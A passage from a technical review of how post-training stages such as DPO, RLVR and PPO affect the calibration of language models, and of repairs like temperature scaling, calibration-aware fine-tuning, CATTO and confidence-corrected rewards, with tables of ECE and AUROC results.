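Huang and colleagues counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after three stages of training. The count rose from 258 after SFT to 621 after DPO, then to 852 after RLVR, even though RLVR rewards verifiably correct responses.

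A count of confident errors does not measure calibration, because it rises when a model gives more confident answers, even if those answers are as reliable as before. Meta's base model gave 1,444 answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, and 2.6% of them were wrong. The Instruct model gave 5,592, of which 10.7% were wrong. Confident errors rose nearly sixteenfold, from 38 to 596, because the Instruct model gave about four times as many confident answers and was wrong about four times as often when it did. Only the higher error rate shows that high confidence had become less trustworthy, and the Tulu error counts alone don't separate it from the increase in confident answers.

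Predictable words can also inflate the confidence measure, because Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Suppose a model gives the name "Paris" a probability of 0.5. If it writes only the name, its confidence is 0.5. If it first writes five predictable words with a probability of 0.99 each, its confidence rises to 0.88, although the probability of the name is still 0.5. If DPO or RLVR made Tulu's answers wordier, the added words could account for some of the extra confident errors.

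The prompt format also changes the counts a great deal. Huang and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models in their usual chat format and then with the plain completion prompts they had used for the base models.

| Model family | Base model | Instruct, chat format | Instruct, plain prompt | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
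| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

They conclude that changes to the model's weights explain most of the overconfidence, but their counts support a weaker conclusion. Without the chat format, confident errors stayed well above the base model's level, so the weights do matter. But in two of the three families, removing the format eliminated more than half of the increase. The counts also vary between the paper's comparisons. For the Qwen3-8B Instruct model, the main comparison gives 1,768 confident errors and this one gives 924. That difference is larger than the whole rise in Tulu's count from SFT to RLVR, so the Tulu measurements need to be repeated under several prompts before anyone relies heavily on them.

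### Confidence in an answer's meaning

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measures confidence in a way that wordiness alone does not affect. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. The largest group is the model's answer, and that group's share of the 50 responses is the model's confidence. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models). The researchers measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

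Nearly all base models, from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and these were usually overconfident. In the paper's Mistral-7B lineage, whose post-trained versions are Zephyr models, the loss of calibration came at the DPO stage. Tulu's confident errors more than doubled at the same stage.

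The paper's explanation is based on the training loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss on representative text by giving its top answer slightly less probability whenever its confidence is 70%. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They argue, without a full proof, that pretraining finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn. SFT uses the same kind of loss, so the argument extends to it. RLHF, DPO and RLVR use other objectives, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them, though it doesn't rule calibration out.

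Like Xie and colleagues' argument about answer frequencies, this theory doesn't predict whether DPO or PPO leaves a model better calibrated, and the experiments don't show it either. The abstract attributes the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning", but the paper counts DPO as a reinforcement-learning method. Its only comparison of successive training stages of the same model uses DPO, so citing it as evidence about PPO would be a mistake.

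The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can also predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. A model can plausibly do this when asked for a capital city, but much less so when asked for a long calculation. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the mathematics questions. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The same kind of post-training can therefore appear to cause underconfidence or overconfidence, depending on the questions, and a ranking of DPO and PPO on one mathematics set might not hold on another.

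### When reinforcement learning follows DPO

Tulu 3 was trained with DPO and then with reinforcement learning, so the larger increase in confident errors during the DPO stage doesn't show that DPO does more harm. Suppose that either method would raise a model's mean confidence from 0.80 to 0.95 and that neither can raise it further. Whichever is applied first adds 0.15 and the other adds nothing, so the first would appear more harmful even though the two methods are equally harmful.

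The stages also differ in purpose and data. The developers trained Tulu with DPO on preference pairs and with RLVR on prompts whose responses a program could check. They chose the final 8B checkpoint for its results on mathematics and on following precise instructions. *Tulu 3* reports that RLVR, the final stage, raised the average benchmark score only from 64.4 to 64.8. Like RLHF with PPO, RLVR used a value model, which the developers initialized from a reward model trained on the DPO preference data. But the reward came from automatic checks, so the stage provides little evidence about what happens when PPO learns from human preferences.

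The sequence can answer the narrower question of what this reinforcement-learning stage does to a model already trained with DPO. To compare the methods, researchers need branches that start from the same SFT checkpoint. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses this design to study the values models express. It compares SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and all three stages with DPO and GRPO in either order. Measuring ECE and AUROC on those five paths would separate the effect of each method from the effect of its position in the training order. The experiment would also need matched prompts and several training lengths.

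The OLMo models would suit such a test. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses separate DPO and RLVR checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B to study how models handle dialects. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran OLMo 2's post-training with the developers' public code, including the original RLVR commands. Outside researchers can therefore repeat the recipe, and could start RLVR directly from the SFT checkpoint. A limited search found no study that reports ECE after each stage for OLMo 2 or OLMo 3.

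## Repairs as tests of the cause

A repair for overconfidence also tests an explanation of it. If dividing every logit by one number restores calibration, training probably just scaled the logits up. If correcting the reward restores calibration, the old reward probably caused the overconfidence. The test is weaker when the repair would help any overconfident model, whatever the cause.

### One temperature for every question

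The simplest repair, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

$$\hat p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{j'}e^{z_{j'}/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. The options keep their order, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. If preference training had multiplied every logit of a calibrated model by 1.5, a temperature of 1.5 would restore the original probabilities exactly.

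Xiao and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on validation data, then tested it on the four poorly calibrated released models they had set out to repair.

| Model | Mixed set: ECE before | After | Removed | ARC: ECE before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 0.1953 | 0.1126 | 42% | 0.1212 | 0.0679 | 44% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.1555 | 0.0665 | 57% | 0.1325 | 0.1160 | 12% |
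| Mistral | 0.2010 | 0.0802 | 60% | 0.1318 | 0.0991 | 25% |
| Vicuna | 0.1422 | 0.0598 | 58% | 0.0852 | 0.0224 | 74% |

On the mixed set, about half of the error behaves like uniform sharpening. This estimate is rough because the models may have had some of the error before preference training. The ARC results are also evidence against a purely uniform effect. If training had only scaled the logits by a single factor, the same temperature should undo the effect on any set of questions, but OLMo 2 lost 57% of its error on one set and 12% on the other.

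A reward that tracks something other than correctness would leave an error that no single temperature can remove. In the earlier example, a calibrated reference model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With $\beta=1$, a reward of 1 for the first option raises its probability to 0.73, and a temperature of 2 brings it back to 0.50. If the second option gets the reward instead, its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.54, and the same temperature lowers it only to 0.41, so the model is still overconfident by 11 percentage points on questions of this kind.

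### A separate weight for entropy

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace the sharpening to the KL penalty that RLHF and DPO share. They split the penalty into two terms:

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is low when the model writes responses that the reference model finds likely. Ordinary preference training gives both terms the weight $\beta$. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives entropy its own weight $\alpha$, which changes the optimum to

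$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. A larger $\alpha$ acts like a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. If judges prefer one of two responses by 60 to 40, the reference model assigns both the same probability, and $\beta=0.1$, then the optimal probability of the preferred response is 98% at $\alpha=0.1$, 88% at $\alpha=0.2$ and 60% at $\alpha=1$.

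They trained a Mistral-7B SFT model on UltraFeedback for one epoch at several values of $\alpha/\beta$, using a DPO-style version of the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

They then measured the normalized probabilities of the answer letters on TruthfulQA and MMLU. In their plots, the DPO model has a clearly higher ECE than the SFT model it started from. ECE falls as $\alpha/\beta$ rises above 1 and soon drops below the SFT model's. Accuracy stays close to the DPO model's, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement.

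Only the weight on entropy changes, while the starting model and the data stay the same, so this is good evidence that the weight controls how overconfident a DPO-style model becomes. It also supports the disputed link between long responses and answer letters, since changing the loss on UltraFeedback's responses changed confidence on exam questions. However, a larger $\alpha$ also flattens the reference model's own preferences, so it would lower the confidence of a model that was overconfident for another reason. ECE fell below the SFT model's, which suggests that the method did more than cancel the effect of DPO.

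The KL penalty restrains sharpening, though too weakly at the usual values of $\beta$, so blaming the penalty itself is slightly misleading. Raising $\beta$ would also help, but it would keep the model closer to the reference model. The algebra applies equally to PPO, but the calibration test used only the DPO-style loss.

### Retraining on correct answers

Xiao and colleagues' main repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is a further round of SFT. It trains a finished model for five epochs on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, minimizing $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $y$ is the letter of the right answer. The training questions come from the same three sources as the mixed test set, while ARC tests whether the repair carries over to questions from another source.

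| Model | Mixed set: ECE after CFT | Change in accuracy (points) | ARC: ECE after CFT | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 0.0239 | +1.8 | 0.0688 | +1.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.0544 | +4.0 | 0.0225 | +4.5 |
| Mistral | 0.0651 | +1.8 | 0.0424 | +3.0 |
| Vicuna | 0.0379 | +1.4 | 0.0331 | +9.4 |

Tulu's ECE on the mixed set fell by 17 points while its accuracy rose by less than 2, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. CFT beat temperature scaling on the mixed set for all four models. On ARC, the two methods were about level for Tulu, and temperature scaling was better for Vicuna. But when ECE covers all four options instead of only the chosen one, temperature scaling did better on the mixed set for every model. For Tulu, its ECE was 0.034, against 0.058 for CFT.

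Xiao and colleagues present CFT as a remedy for preference collapse, but its success is weak evidence that preference collapse caused the overconfidence. SFT on answer letters rewards a model for matching how often each letter is right, regardless of what made it overconfident. Vicuna probably never had preference training, yet CFT cut its ECE on the mixed set by 73%, compared with 65% for OLMo 2 and 68% for Mistral. Applying CFT to the SFT checkpoints of the other models would show how much of the repair is specific to damage from DPO.

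Xiao and colleagues also ask when a model can become calibrated without losing accuracy. They define a target model $\pi^*$ as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. A model less accurate than the target is in the "calibratable regime", where it can in principle reach zero ECE at its current accuracy. A more accurate one is in the "non-calibratable regime", where some error must remain. They measure the distance from the target by the average difference between the two models' option probabilities, which they call the target calibration error (TCE). It is never smaller than the ECE averaged over all options. They prove that for every level of accuracy there is some model with

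$$\mathrm{TCE}(\pi)\le 2\,\bigl|\mathrm{ACC}(\pi^*)-\mathrm{ACC}(\pi)\bigr|$$

For example, if the target is right on 60% of questions, there is a model that is right on 55% and has an ECE of at most 0.10. Other models with the same accuracy can have a much higher ECE.

The proof assumes that a model can represent any probability distribution, which undermines the division into regimes. If a model is right on 83% of questions, setting its confidence in the chosen option to 0.83 every time leaves its answers unchanged and reduces its ECE for the chosen option to zero. The target must therefore be at least as accurate as this model. The same argument applies to any model, so none would be in the non-calibratable regime under this measure of ECE. A real threshold would have to come from the limits of architectures and training methods, and Xiao and colleagues leave open where it lies.

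Regularized CFT also trains on the words of the questions, which raises accuracy, and adds a penalty on miscalibration. In each epoch, it sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, calculates the accuracy in each bin and pulls the model's confidence towards that accuracy. Tulu's accuracy on the mixed set rose from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090, but on ARC its accuracy was 79.9%, no better than with plain CFT. The experiments show a trade-off between accuracy and calibration during training. Training without the penalty gave an accuracy of 90% but poor calibration. Training on the penalty alone gave a nearly perfect ECE but an accuracy of 25%, the same as guessing.

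Xie and colleagues recommend SFT after reinforcement learning, using the model's own correct answers as training text for free-form tasks. This cut the average ECE of the released Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 0.163 to 0.034. They did not try it on the GRPO and DPO models they had trained themselves, so their results can't show whether calibration is easier to repair after GRPO or after DPO.

### Constraining token confidence during DPO

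Parikh and colleagues designed CATTO to constrain the absolute size of token probabilities during DPO. It adds a second loss that applies to every token in both responses. For a token in the chosen response, the added loss is

$$\tilde z\,(1-c)+(1-\tilde z)\,c\qquad\text{with}\qquad\tilde z=\sigma\bigl(p_{y}-p_{\bar y}\bigr)$$

$c$ is the probability of the model's most likely token, $p_y$ is the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text, and $p_{\bar y}$ is the probability of that token's strongest competitor. $\tilde z$ is a proxy for the unknown chance that the model's prediction is right. In the rejected response, $1-\tilde z$ replaces $\tilde z$.

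The training text determines whether the proxy is above or below 0.5, but the model's own probabilities determine how far. If the model gives the next token 0.90 and its competitor 0.05, the proxy is 0.70, whether such predictions are right 95% or 60% of the time. An overconfident model therefore inflates the target meant to correct it. The proxy also always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, because the two probabilities differ by at most 1. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that badly wrong probabilities may weaken the signal.

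Parikh and colleagues prove that the expected loss with true correctness in place of the proxy is an upper bound on ECE, but calibrated confidence does not minimize this bound. If predictions are right 70% of the time, a calibrated confidence of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.42, while full confidence gives 0.30. The loss pushes confidence up wherever the model's top token matches the chosen text and down wherever it doesn't. It also pushes confidence down where the model strongly predicts the rejected text, which is probably an important source of the improvement.

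When Qwen3 4B was trained and tested on the same dataset, CATTO had a lower ECE than plain DPO on all five datasets. The largest drop was on SNLI, from 26.74 to 19.13 points, though a 3.2-point rise in accuracy could account for up to two fifths of it. Averaged over the five datasets, ECE fell from 25.0 to 21.2. A simpler variant used the same proxy with binary cross-entropy, which is lowest when confidence equals the proxy. It reached 22.1, so most of the drop doesn't depend on CATTO's particular loss. After training on MMLU, CATTO also had a lower ECE than DPO on all five of the other datasets, by 1.5 to 10.4 points.

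CATTO removed about 15% of the DPO model's average ECE. Unconstrained probabilities may account for more of the error than that, since the added loss constrains them imperfectly. But the SFT model was already as badly calibrated as the DPO model in these runs, so much of the error CATTO removed probably arose before DPO.

### Correcting the reward for stated confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* offers repairs for both PPO and DPO that target the same suspected cause, the reward's bias towards high stated scores. PPO-M corrects the reward model. Leng and colleagues take ordinary preference pairs, attach a random high score $h$ or low score $\ell$ to each response, and fine-tune an existing reward model $R$ with the loss

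$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(\hat x,y_w,h)-R(\hat x,y_w,\ell)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(\hat x,y_l,\ell)-R(\hat x,y_l,h)\bigr)$$

where $\hat x$ is the prompt with a request for a confidence score. The reward model learns to prefer the high score after a chosen response and the low score after a rejected one. PPO then runs with score requests in some of the prompts.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the stated score from the response, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards:

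$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

The score $s$ ranges from 0 to 1. If a response's reward is 1 above the average, a score of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward and a score of 0.2 subtracts 0.6. If the reward is 1 below the average, the signs reverse.

CDPO adds the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the ordinary DPO loss, replacing $R$ with the implicit reward. These terms directly train the odds of a high score against a low one.

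The three repairs correct the direction of the bias, but none teaches a model to state 70% confidence when it is right 70% of the time. If a response has a 70% chance of beating the average reward by 1 and a 30% chance of falling short by 1, the expected adjustment in PPO-C is $0.8(s-0.5)$, where $s$ is the stated confidence. This adjustment is greatest at full confidence. The comparisons in PPO-M and CDPO likewise favour high confidence for any kind of response that judges choose more often than not.

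In the clearest test of the reward's role in PPO, changing the reward reduced Llama-3-8B's overconfidence without replacing PPO. With score requests and the original reward model, which had pushed the stated scores towards 10, the average ECE with direct answers was 0.459. With the same requests, the corrected reward model lowered it to 0.375 and raised average AUROC from 0.506 to 0.556. PPO-C reached an ECE of 0.334 and an AUROC of 0.542.

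Leng and colleagues also tested CDPO on Mistral-7B, starting from the finished DPO model. As a control, they continued training the DPO model with ordinary DPO on the new pairs, without the confidence comparisons. The table gives ECE with direct answers.

| Test set | PPO | PPO-M | DPO | DPO on new data | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.8675 | 0.7963 | 0.8704 | 0.8057 | 0.6767 |
| SciQ | 0.0973 | 0.0108 | 0.0845 | 0.0149 | 0.0967 |
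| CommonsenseQA | 0.1772 | 0.1163 | 0.1770 | 0.1157 | 0.0513 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.3335 | 0.2450 | 0.2912 | 0.2124 | 0.1040 |
| Object Counting | 0.5008 | 0.4248 | 0.5149 | 0.4336 | 0.3955 |
| Professional exams | 0.4303 | 0.3716 | 0.4321 | 0.3649 | 0.2574 |
| **Average ECE** | 0.401 | 0.327 | 0.395 | 0.325 | 0.264 |
| **Average AUROC** | 0.540 | 0.516 | 0.553 | 0.541 | 0.609 |

Ordinary DPO on the new pairs achieved about half of CDPO's improvement, both on CommonsenseQA and on average over the six sets. It lowered ECE on every set, although average accuracy rose by less than 1 point. The DPO loss therefore doesn't always inflate stated confidence. With different preference pairs, filtered for a clear gap in quality, it made the same model less overconfident.

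The new data alone did not make the direct answers' scores more informative. Average AUROC fell slightly with ordinary DPO and rose only with CDPO's confidence comparisons. With chain of thought, ordinary DPO on the new data lowered ECE from 0.329 to 0.241 and raised AUROC from 0.564 to 0.609, while CDPO reached an ECE of 0.184 and an AUROC of 0.657.

CDPO lowered ECE on every test except SciQ, where ECE rose slightly. AUROC on SciQ still rose from 0.581 to 0.724, so the model's scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than before the repair. The model got 89% of these questions right, so CDPO probably made it underconfident on an easy test.

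PPO-M shows the opposite pattern in Mistral-7B. It lowered ECE on all six datasets, but average AUROC fell to 0.516, close to chance. Lower confidence on all answers would produce this result. Its ECE is also almost identical to that of ordinary DPO on the new data, so the confidence scores in the training pairs may not have mattered. PPO with a reward model fine-tuned on the new pairs without confidence scores would show whether they did, but this control is missing.

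The CDPO model received extra training after its DPO stage, and that training put low confidence scores directly into its text, whereas PPO learns only from scores the model writes. CDPO's larger gains therefore don't show that overconfidence is easier to repair after DPO than after PPO. CDPO did not reduce general quality, scoring 15.9 on Arena-Hard against 13.4 for the original DPO model. PPO-M scored 9.9 against 10.5 for standard PPO.
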